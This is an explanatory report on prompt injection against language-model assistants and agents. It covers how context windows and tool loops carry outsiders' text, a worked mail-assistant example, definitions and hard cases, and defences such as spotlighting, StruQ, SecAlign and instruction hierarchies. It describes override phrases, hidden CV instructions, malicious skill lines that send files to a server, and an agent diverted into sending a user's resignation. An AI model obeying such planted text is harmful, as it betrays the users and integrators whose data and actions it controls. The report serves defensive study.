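# Prompt Injection as a Known Vulnerability of AI Components: Causes, Severity and Documentation

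## Language models as parts of larger systems

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model is meant to process, such as an email to summarise, and the model follows them. Every current language model is susceptible to some degree. A model on its own only produces text, so the amount of harm depends on what the rest of the software lets the model read and what it does with the model's output.

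### What the model reads

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for some models, also pieces of images or sound). Engineers usually measure length in tokens, and every model has a limit on how many it can handle in one request.

The context window is the single sequence of tokens that the model reads before it produces output. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the window a "working memory", distinct from the far larger body of text Anthropic trained the model on. Windows have become very large. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the estimate in Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

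The context window fills up during a job as user messages, replies, tool descriptions and tool results are added to it. Earlier material stays there unless the software removes or condenses it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. The accumulation matters more for prompt injection, because an email that the model read at the start of a job is normally still in the window at the end.

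Most of the models that companies build on are trained to handle conversations, so the text in the context window is a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses the labels *system* (OpenAI itself), *developer* (whoever builds the application), *user* (the person at the keyboard), *assistant* (the model's own earlier output) and *tool* (whatever another program returned). The application, rather than the model, attaches these labels. The user label covers input from end users, but OpenAI also describes it as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so one user message can hold a person's request followed directly by a document that a stranger wrote.

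The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the builder of an application puts into the window: what the assistant is for, how it should behave, what it should leave alone. One example in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a long statement of how the company wants Claude to think and act, is an airline whose system prompt forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss current weather conditions. The airline gives no reason, and the customer may never see the instruction. (In OpenAI's scheme these instructions go into a developer message, because OpenAI keeps the system label for itself.)

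### How text turns into action

A language model cannot send an email just by producing text; it needs tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes tool use as a contract. The application's programmers list the available operations, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. When an operation fits the task, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. According to the guide, the model "never runs anything on its own". The application's code carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

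In the industry, a language model that uses tools in a loop is called an agent. The application sends the conversation to the model, which replies with a tool call and a signal that it has stopped to use a tool. The application runs the call, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some other reason, usually because it has produced a final answer. Because each request includes the earlier messages, content that arrived in the second pass can still influence the tool call in the sixth.

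A tool's results enter the model's context window as text, alongside its instructions. In Anthropic's format, they arrive inside a message with the user label, in a block that identifies them as tool results. The block identifies the tool that returned the text but not who wrote it, so a tool that searches an inbox will return a colleague's note and a stranger's advertisement in the same kind of block. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that tool outputs typically re-enter an agent's context "without explicit trust marking".

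Some tools run outside the application. Anthropic, for example, runs web search on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the application receives anything. By the time the application's code can inspect the pages, the model has usually read them and acted on what it read, at least by choosing the next search.

### Who controls which part

In this report, a component is a language model, together with any safeguards its maker ships with it, that serves as one part of a larger system. The host system is the product or process around the component, including its data, tools, permissions and users. The maker supplies the component, and the integrator builds it into a host system. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but very often the integrator is a customer who knows the maker only through its documentation.

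The makers have their own words for these parties, which can confuse a reader who moves between their documents.

| Party | OpenAI's term | Anthropic's term | What the party can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Anthropic | The model's training, the rules nobody else can override, the safeguards that ship with the model |
| Integrator | Developer | Operator | The system prompt, the tools, the data sources, the permissions, and the model's default behaviour within the maker's limits |
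| User | User | User | The request, plus whatever the integrator leaves open |
| Outsider | Source of untrusted text | Non-principal party | Only the content that they write and the host system lets in |

Instructions from these parties can conflict, so the makers rank them. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then its adjustable system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and images come last, under the heading "No Authority". Anthropic's order is similar but looser. Integrators can narrow what users may change or widen it up to the integrator's own level, but they cannot remove certain user entitlements. Anthropic defines parties by their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is treated as an integrator.

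Text from outsiders often contains instructions with no malicious intent. If a user shares an email that asks for something, Claude should treat the request as a fact about the email and decide what to do based on what its user and operator want. OpenAI also says that a model should ignore instructions in untrusted text unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. For example, a user might reasonably tell an assistant, "Do what Maria asks in her last message," which makes Maria's email a source of legitimate instructions.

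These rankings describe how makers want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. It revised the document in August 2026, but the changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern other matters. An operating system blocks access to a locked file regardless of what the file contains, whereas a model's ranking of instructions comes largely from training and is only as reliable as that training.

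### A mail assistant, step by step

Suppose the IT department of a furniture company builds an email assistant for its staff. The department is the integrator, and it buys access to a model from a maker. The assistant has tools to search the employee's inbox, search the company's files, and send messages.

Language models are commonly built into larger systems. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of attacks on email agents, divides an email agent into the model, the mail service and a layer of software between them. The middle layer assembles the prompts, defines the tools, keeps track of the task and passes the model's tool calls to the mail service. The model can read and act on mail only through software that the integrator chose or wrote.

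An employee, Ana, now asks the assistant to answer the timber supplier's question about Thursday's delivery.

1. The host system fills the context window with the system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools and Ana's request. All of this text comes from inside the company.

2. The model produces a call to the inbox search, with the supplier's name as the search term. The host system runs the search and adds two emails to the window. Here an outsider's text enters for the first time, and it includes the subject lines, the sender's display name and any attachment that the tool converts to text. The supplier wants to know how late the warehouse accepts lorries.

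3. The model produces a call to the file search and looks for warehouse hours. Back come the warehouse's own timetable and a haulage contractor's leaflet, which a colleague saved to the shared folder last year. This is the second entry of outside text. It is easier to overlook, because the leaflet has been sitting among the company's own documents.

4. The model produces a call to the sending tool, with the supplier's address and a two-line reply: deliveries until four o'clock. The host system checks that the assistant may send to this address, sends the message and returns a confirmation. No outsider wrote the confirmation, but the supplier's emails and the contractor's leaflet were both in the window when the model composed the call.

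5. The model tells Ana that the reply has gone out. It makes no further tool call, and the loop ends. If the supplier writes back and Ana asks the assistant to continue, that new email will be a third entry.

Other designs give attackers more places to insert instructions. If the IT department had installed a tool from an outside vendor, the vendor's description would have been in the context window from step 1, and Chu lists hidden instructions in tool descriptions as a known threat. Some assistants also keep notes between sessions, so a document that the model reads today can affect an unrelated job weeks later, when nobody remembers it.

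For this job, the integrator cannot simply keep outsiders' text away from the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) examines a similar assistant that arranges meetings by email. In the conventional design, the assistant's instructions, the user's calendar and the correspondence share one context window. The other person's emails are untrusted, unlike the user's request, but the assistant cannot work out when that person is free without reading them.

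*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a sample request in which the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender requests, drawing on recent mail. The assistant has to read the email to find out what to look for, so an outsider directs the search with the user's permission.

### Permissions, boundaries and what is left over

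Security engineers already have terms for much of this. In *Permission*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a permission as an "authorization to perform some action on a system". The furniture company's assistant has permission to send messages. The IT department could have let it write only drafts, and that choice affects how much damage an attack can do.

A trust boundary is a line between areas of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses the line may need checking or blocking, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. The supplier's email crosses such a line when it arrives in Ana's inbox. When the host system copies the email into the context window, it sits next to the system prompt, which instructs the model. The contractor's leaflet crossed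 the line a year ago, when a colleague saved it in the company's file store, so a diagram that draws the boundary around the file store would place the leaflet on the trusted side.

Residual risk is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", according to one of several near-identical definitions in NIST's *residual risk*. Similarly, a component's residual susceptibility is its remaining tendency to follow injected instructions after training and the stated safeguards have been applied. Susceptibility is a property of the component under stated conditions, and its maker can test for it, whereas risk is a property of the host system. The same model, with the same susceptibility, poses less risk in an assistant that drafts replies for Ana to read than in one that sends them unread.

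### What each side cannot see

Estimating the risk of the furniture company's assistant requires knowledge of both the model and the company, which hardly anyone has.

The maker knows how it trained the model and can test it at length, but it does not know that this assistant can search the shared folder or that contractors' leaflets end up there. Anthropic explains that when the integrator writes its own tools, the model receives only each tool's description and results, never the code behind it. OpenAI says more broadly that, in applications built on its models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees and does. A reply that looks like a harmless draft from inside the conversation may go straight to a customer.

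The integrator, here the IT department, has the opposite problem. It knows its folders, staff and permissions, but it did not train the model and generally cannot inspect that training. Developers may not know about the system messages that OpenAI adds to their conversations. Some models also reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI withholds that reasoning from developers, though it sometimes provides a summary. It does this partly because the reasoning may contain content that breaks OpenAI's own rules and partly for competitive reasons. If the assistant does something strange after reading an email, the department can examine the email and the tool call, but perhaps not the reasoning in between.

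A model's maker also knows more than its customers about which tools the model uses well. Anthropic publishes descriptions for a few common tools, such as one for editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact descriptions. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same work. The furniture company's file search is a custom tool. Its IT department can try the assistant on a few dozen of its own emails, but it would struggle to repeat the maker's testing, and it can't learn what that testing found about planted instructions unless the maker documents it.

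## What counts as prompt injection

A developer that wants to document how often its model follows planted instructions has to decide which attacks count as prompt injection. Since 2022, people have used the term to cover different sets of attacks.

### From a translation trick to planted web pages

Preamble, an AI security company, seems to have been the first to report prompt injection. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI on May 3, 2022, after finding the weakness in classification tasks on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the matter private until September 22. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the May report. Preamble called the attack "command injection", according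 to PrivacyTools' copy of the Wikipedia article.

The attack was already famous by the time Preamble went public. On September 11, Riley Goodside, who was posting experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, asked the model to translate a text into French. The text was an English instruction to ignore the directions above and output a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the joke phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but the result was the same.

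The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name a day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took it from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so the visitor can type part of a command and get the database to run it. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly joined the developer's instructions to the user's text. Passing the command and the visitor's text separately is a good remedy for SQL injection, and Willison hoped for a similar remedy for prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with then-current language models.

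The first well-known case of prompt injection involved a Twitter bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io used to reply to posts about remote work. Users made the bot repeat ridiculous phrases and disclose its instructions. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes hundreds of people trying the trick before the bot shut down.

In all of these cases the attacker typed the text to the model, and only the developer's wishes were overridden. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user. They put instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, and named this indirect prompt injection. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and they found that text on the page could steer it even when the user could not see that text. They also described sending the instructions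 by email, hiding them in images, and tricking users into pasting them. The victim of such an attack could be a user who had typed nothing unusual.

### Three conditions

A definition that fits both the translation trick and the planted web page needs three conditions. Prompt injection succeeds when all of them hold:

1. The content comes from a party without authority to give that instruction in the task at hand.
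2. The model treats the content as an instruction.
3. The model's behaviour departs from what the authorised party wants.

Whether someone has authority under the first condition depends on the instruction. In Anthropic's airline example, a customer may tell the assistant to look up a flight but may not lift the airline's ban on discussing the weather. If the customer persuades the assistant to ignore the ban, the injection is direct because it comes from the person using the system. An injection is indirect if a third party wrote the injected text.

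None of the conditions requires malice. Suppose a newsletter invites readers to reply if they want to stay subscribed, and an assistant that was only supposed to summarise the newsletter replies. This was not an attack, so an incident log should probably leave it out. A developer testing its model should still care, because an attacker could exploit the same behaviour.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, put a similar definition into symbols. The model reads a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as web pages and tool results. The attacker places a text x in u for a direct injection, or in one of the pieces of d for an indirect one. The model produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the rules in force. The attacker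 wants the x that gets as close as possible to

sup Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over every possible text of a given length. The formula contains a probability because the same model can respond differently to the same text. It also describes the best attack that anyone could write, whereas a test uses only the attacks that the testers thought of or managed to generate.

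Direct and indirect injection look alike in this notation, but *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are different failures. In an indirect injection, the agent takes a command from a source with no right to issue one. In a direct injection, the source is a legitimate user whose goal conflicts with higher-ranking rules. A host system that could perfectly verify who wrote each instruction would therefore stop the supplier's planted command but not the airline's customer.

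### Jailbreaks, poisoning, phishing and false facts

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as trying to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and argues that prompt injection requires joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). More experienced people confused the terms too. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits an online discussion involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake with changing its author's mind.

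Damianakis and Psounis conclude that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither contains the other. A customer who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has broken the shop's rules but none of the model maker's, so this is injection without a jailbreak. A person who uses role-play to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt has performed a jailbreak but not an injection, because there was no integrator's instruction to override. An attack that breaks both the integrator's and the model maker's rules belongs to both categories.

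Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The same web page could be used for either attack. The page poisons a model if the maker collects it for training and the model learns an unwanted behavior from it, which is then passed on to every integrator who uses the model. Prompt injection occurs when an assistant opens the page during a job and follows the instructions in it, which affects that job. A planted instruction that returns through an assistant's saved notes is still injection, because it arrives through the context window and the model has not changed.

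Phishing targets people, but the wording of a message does not always reveal whether it is meant for a person or an AI system. In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. According to Willison, the email never mentioned AI and was phrased as though its instructions were for the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filters for injected prompts. Such an email is a prompt injection when Copilot acts on it, though an employee who followed the same instructions and sent off the company's secrets would have fallen for phishing.

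Plain misinformation does not meet the second condition. If a web page gives the wrong closing time for a warehouse and the furniture company's assistant passes it on to the supplier, the assistant has done what Ana asked, with bad information. A useful check is whether the behaviour would have been right if the statement had been true. Here it would, so the remedy is better fact-checking. A page that argues a false case at length and persuades the model without telling it what to do also fails the condition.

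Some statements of fact, however, work as commands. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a routine task, preparing a product offer, along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo from an untrusted source claimed that the offer required these details. The memo did not change the task or tell the model to abandon anything. In 90 of the 120 trials, a trusted policy restricted the use of the details, and in 40 of those 90 the model put protected details into its tool call anyway.

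A memo that falsely says someone's income is "required" for an offer can be prompt injection or misinformation, depending on the policy. If the policy forbids sharing the income, it would do so even if the memo were accurate, so a model that shares it has followed the memo over the policy, and all three conditions for prompt injection hold. If there is no policy, the model has arguably just believed a false claim about what the offer needs.

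### Hard cases

#### A pasted document

Ana pastes a contract from a stranger's website into the chat and asks for a summary. The contract contains a planted instruction. The injection is indirect because the stranger wrote the instruction, even though Ana pasted it. Greshake and colleagues call this a user-driven injection.

Published definitions do not classify this case clearly. Damianakis and Psounis give no authority to text quoted inside a user's message, yet their notation classifies anything in that message as direct injection. NIST calls an attack direct only when the attacker is the system's primary user, which Ana is not. But NIST's glossary also contrasts indirect injection with "user-provided input", which the pasted contract is. A maker that sorts its test results by where the text arrived will therefore classify this case differently from a maker that sorts them by who wrote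 the text.

#### A CV with hidden text

An applicant adds white text on a white background to a CV, telling any screening software to recommend approval. This is prompt injection because the applicant has no authority over the screening, and if the model complies, the employer gets a recommendation it did not want. The concealment is good evidence of intent, but the same sentence in ordinary black type would also count. Hidden text that only lists invented qualifications would not count, because it lies about the applicant without telling the software what to do.

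A CV containing injected instructions can be a direct or an indirect prompt injection depending on the host system, even if the file and the damage are identical. The injection is indirect if a recruiter uploads the CV, because the applicant is a third party, but direct if the applicant uploads it to a chatbot that handles applications, because the applicant is then the user.

#### A manager's legitimate request

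Ana's manager emails to ask for the delivery schedule. As with Maria's email, the assistant should send the schedule if Ana has told it to deal with her manager's requests, but not if she asked only for a summary of her inbox. The manager's authority over Ana does not extend to her assistant. An assistant that sends the schedule anyway has acted without authorisation, though Ana may well be happy with the result. It would probably also have sent the schedule to a stranger who forged the manager's address.

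Siu and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of tests for agents. One of them wrote a plausible innocent scenario for each of the 45 injected tasks. For instance, adding an outsider as owner of a software project could be part of bringing in a new technical lead. This shows that the requested action alone cannot identify an attack. It is weaker evidence against filters that look for suspicious content, because some of the innocent scenarios are strained. People occasionally forward a login code to a trusted partner, but a filter that flagged every such request would not often be wrong.

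#### Tool descriptions and skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a specialised job such as making slide presentations. Users often install skills that strangers wrote. The agent first sees a short description and opens the full instructions when it decides they apply. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that defences which separate instructions from data are of little use here, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

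Schmotz and colleagues' test files include a presentation skill with an extra line telling the agent to back up each edited file to a particular server. They ran such cases under different policies. Following the line was correct when the system prompt authorised backups to the server, and a security failure when it prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations. They considered the result ambiguous when there was no policy, because a benchmark that penalises every such action would reward agents for refusing ordinary work.

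The second condition is met by design, so whether this counts as prompt injection depends on the other two. By installing the skill, the user gives its author some say over how the agent makes slides, but not over where the company's files go. If the company has approved the server, though, nothing has gone wrong, and nobody could tell from the skill file alone whether it has.

Tool descriptions raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, rank the tool definitions in an application's own code high, next to the developer's instructions. They give no authority to descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Taken literally, that can't be quite right, because a model has to rely on a tool's description to use the tool. An outside vendor can reasonably specify the date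 format for its calendar tool, but if it also tells the model to copy the user's recent emails into the notes field, it exceeds any authority it gained when the tool was installed.

#### A provider that steers the agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied personal agents that volunteer recommendations. In their tests, a provider could write only the content attached to its own product. It could not change public facts about the product, see the user's private information or gain extra permissions. The provider used this content to tell the agent, in general terms, to keep the product in focus, relate it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with next steps. The agent filled in the personal details, and the user still made the final choice.

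The first two conditions clearly hold. As Wang and colleagues put it, permission to publish content about a product does not imply authority to direct the user's agent. The third is harder, because the recommended product may be perfectly good. They handled this by running each task twice, with the same facts and the same user, and changing only the provider's content. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the product more often under the steering content in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The difference between the paired runs is the provider's influence, however defensible any single recommendation looks. (The size of the effect on real people is unknown.)

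Ordinary sales copy is not prompt injection, because it gives the agent reasons rather than instructions. An airline's instruction to its own assistant to favour the airline's flights is not prompt injection either. Customers may have grounds to complain, but the airline is the integrator and has the authority to give that instruction.

### How definitions change the count

Damianakis and Psounis find that the standards bodies agree on little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection, and AI makers do not all agree even on that distinction.

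| Publisher | What counts | Is direct injection included? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways | Yes |
| NIST | Attacks that exploit the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt | Yes, as one type of "direct prompting attack" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card (2026) | A user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, or malicious instructions in material that a tool supplies | Yes, with a separate rate |
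| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card (2025) | Elements of the agent's environment that try to divert it from the user's instructions | No |

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a widely used list of the top risks in applications built on language models. SC Media reports that OWASP's definition of prompt injection was closely tied to jailbreaks in 2023 and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect techniques by 2025. According to the security company Akamai, the 2026 edition widened the definition again. OpenAI's wording comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and Anthropic's is as quoted by Willison.

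Suppose the furniture company's IT department finds four problems in a month. One employee gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt. Another uses role-play to get abusive text that the maker trained the model to refuse, on a subject the system prompt doesn't mention. A supplier's email makes the assistant forward a price list, and a sentence in the contractor's leaflet makes it insert an advertisement in a reply. Anthropic's 2025 wording covers the last two. NIST's covers all but the role-play, which is a jailbreak that overrides nothing in the system prompt. OWASP's covers all four, and so does OpenAI's, which puts two under each of its two headings. If Ana had pasted the supplier's email into the chat herself, neither of OpenAI's headings would clearly fit, because she was not trying to override anything and no tool supplied the text.

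Failure rates are just as sensitive to the mix of attacks counted. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. Its combined rate would be 1.91% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.42% in a test with nine direct attacks for every indirect one.

Counts of real incidents have a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list kept prompt injection in first place despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents. The number could be low partly because companies log prompt injections as something else. A company may well log a malicious skill as a compromised supplier, and it may log an email like EchoLeak's as phishing.

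The definition should include direct injection, because an integrator with a public chatbot has good reason to worry about attacks from its users. But an IT department whose users are its own colleagues has more to fear from indirect injection through the emails they receive. A single combined rate would mislead both, so a maker should publish separate rates for direct and indirect injection and specify which one includes pasted text.

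## Why language models follow instructions in untrusted text

Ana's request and the supplier's email have different authors and different authority, but the model receives both as parts of one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the design of a standard language model stops it from acting on a sentence in the email. Whether it does depends on its training, and no training covers every sentence an attacker could write.

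### One sequence of tokens

Before the model reads a conversation, software joins the messages end to end. It turns labels such as *user* and *tool* into marker tokens that show where each message starts and stops. The model processes these markers the same way it processes words.

The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. In a standard model the word "send" has the same embedding in the system prompt, in Ana's request and in the supplier's email. The numbers then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at one position by mixing in numbers from others. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this update into two sums:

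update = Σ αⱼvⱼ (over trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (over untrusted positions)

Here vⱼ is the contribution of position j, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives it. The supplier's email is in the second sum, so a command planted in the email affects the output through the same sum as the question about Thursday's delivery. If all the email's weights were zero, the email could not affect the output, but the model could not answer the supplier's question either.

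How the model handles the mixture depends on its training. At first a model learns only to continue text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, consider ordinary instruction tuning a core cause of prompt injection, because it teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers try to correct this with further examples in which the labels determine which text to obey. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these labels are few and are set during training. If an integrator invented a new label for contractors' leaflets, the model would have had no training on it.

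### The SQL comparison

SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, has a reliable cure. Suppose the furniture company's website looks up suppliers by name and pastes whatever the visitor typed into this command:

`SELECT email FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Miller'`

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can type a working command after the apostrophe, and the database will run it.

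The cure is a parameterised query:

`SELECT email FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends the command and the name separately. The database engine treats whatever replaces the question mark as a value to compare with the names in the table. It handles O'Brien like any other name, and the attacker's text matches no supplier. The programmer does not have to anticipate particular attacks, because the engine keeps every input separate from the command.

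Chen and colleagues trace the same mistake back to early payphones. The phone network sent a 2600-hertz tone over the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up. A hobbyist known as Captain Crunch realised that anyone who played this tone into the handset could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. Phone companies eventually moved their signals to a separate channel. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, argue that language models are in a worse position than the old phone networks. Later versions of those networks kept control tones at frequencies that speech rarely reached, whereas planted and genuine instructions are both ordinary words.

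A prompt has no equivalent of the question-mark placeholder in a parameterized SQL query. An integrator can write "the email begins here", but this is more text for the model to interpret.

### The argument that the flaw is inherent

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. Databases treat instructions differently from data, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

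David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into acting for somebody with fewer privileges. The supplier cannot open the furniture company's files, but Ana's assistant can, and the supplier can write to the assistant. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises engineers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

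The argument that susceptibility is inherent has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. The model infers which text has authority, and nothing enforces the answer.
3. Useful tasks require the model to act on some of the requests it finds in data, so no rule about a sentence's form or location can separate good requests from bad ones.

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI published a similar conclusion about its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering. In one test, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but it came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI still expected to keep reducing the risk.

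The diagnosis was the same in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel blamed prompt injection on the single token sequence and the lack of any reliable way to enforce privileges within it.

### Marking the data

If everything has to share one channel, an integrator can at least make the untrusted text look different. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three forms of this technique, which they call spotlighting. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between words, so that a line of the supplier's email becomes "how^late^can^we^deliver". Encoding converts the whole document into a code the model can read, such as base64. In each case, the integrator uses the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the model not to obey any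 instructions in the marked text.

Delimiting is weak because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. The other forms did much better in a summarisation test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where datamarking reduced the share of successful attacks from about 50% to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. But the 1,000 test documents all contained variations on one simple attack, an instruction to output a single keyword, and the models date from 2023. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

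Hines and colleagues admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later reported that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. If so, spotlighting helps more by garbling familiar attacks than by telling the model who wrote the text, and its success against one set of phrases is weak evidence that it will work against others.

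### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ tries to give language models something like the parameterised query. The application submits the instruction and the data separately, and a program joins them with reserved marker tokens. The program deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Ordinary code enforces this part, much as it does in database security.

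The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged and added a stray instruction to the data in most of the others. The correct answer always followed the real instruction and ignored the stray one. With the resulting system, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either of two small open models. The strongest attack that a computer optimised against the Llama model still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97% before the training.

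*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of responses to inputs that contain a planted instruction. One response answers the real instruction and the other answers the planted one. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts this method for agents. It varies the position of the planted instruction and uses the model's own answers as training examples, so that training changes the model's response to injections but alters its other behavior as little as possible.

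SecAlign stopped nearly all of the optimised attacks that had beaten StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) then introduced a stronger attack, which requires full access to the model's weights and succeeded up to 70% of the time against these defences. Most attackers do not have such access to a commercial model. The result still shows that training gives a model a strong tendency to respect the boundary between instructions and data, whereas a database engine enforces that boundary no matter how much the attacker knows.

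### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ separates two kinds of text, but makers usually want to rank several. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of OpenAI's ranking. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranking messages still allow, and Cᵢ the set that the next message would accept. Then:

- if the two sets overlap, the allowed set becomes Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ;
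- if they do not, the lower message is ignored and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the furniture company's system prompt allows replies only to a supplier's registered address. An email that asks for a reply to another address conflicts with this, so the model should ignore the request. But an email that asks the assistant to attach the current price list may not conflict with anything the company or Ana has written, so the formula would allow it. OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool outputs no authority unless someone delegates it to them, but the model then has to work out when Ana has done so.

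Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on the hierarchy using conflicting messages that a second model wrote, tested and revised. Short programs checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, for example by keeping a PIN secret. The training set also contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can score well on security by refusing everything. Without these requests, the model scored 0.83 instead of 0.95 for avoiding needless refusals. Training on the full set raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

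This is the best reply to the premise that the model merely infers authority. A model can infer authority well, and training can make it much better at doing so.

### How models represent who is speaking

A model could resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. The difference matters for new kinds of attack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internal workings of models to find out which explanation is right.

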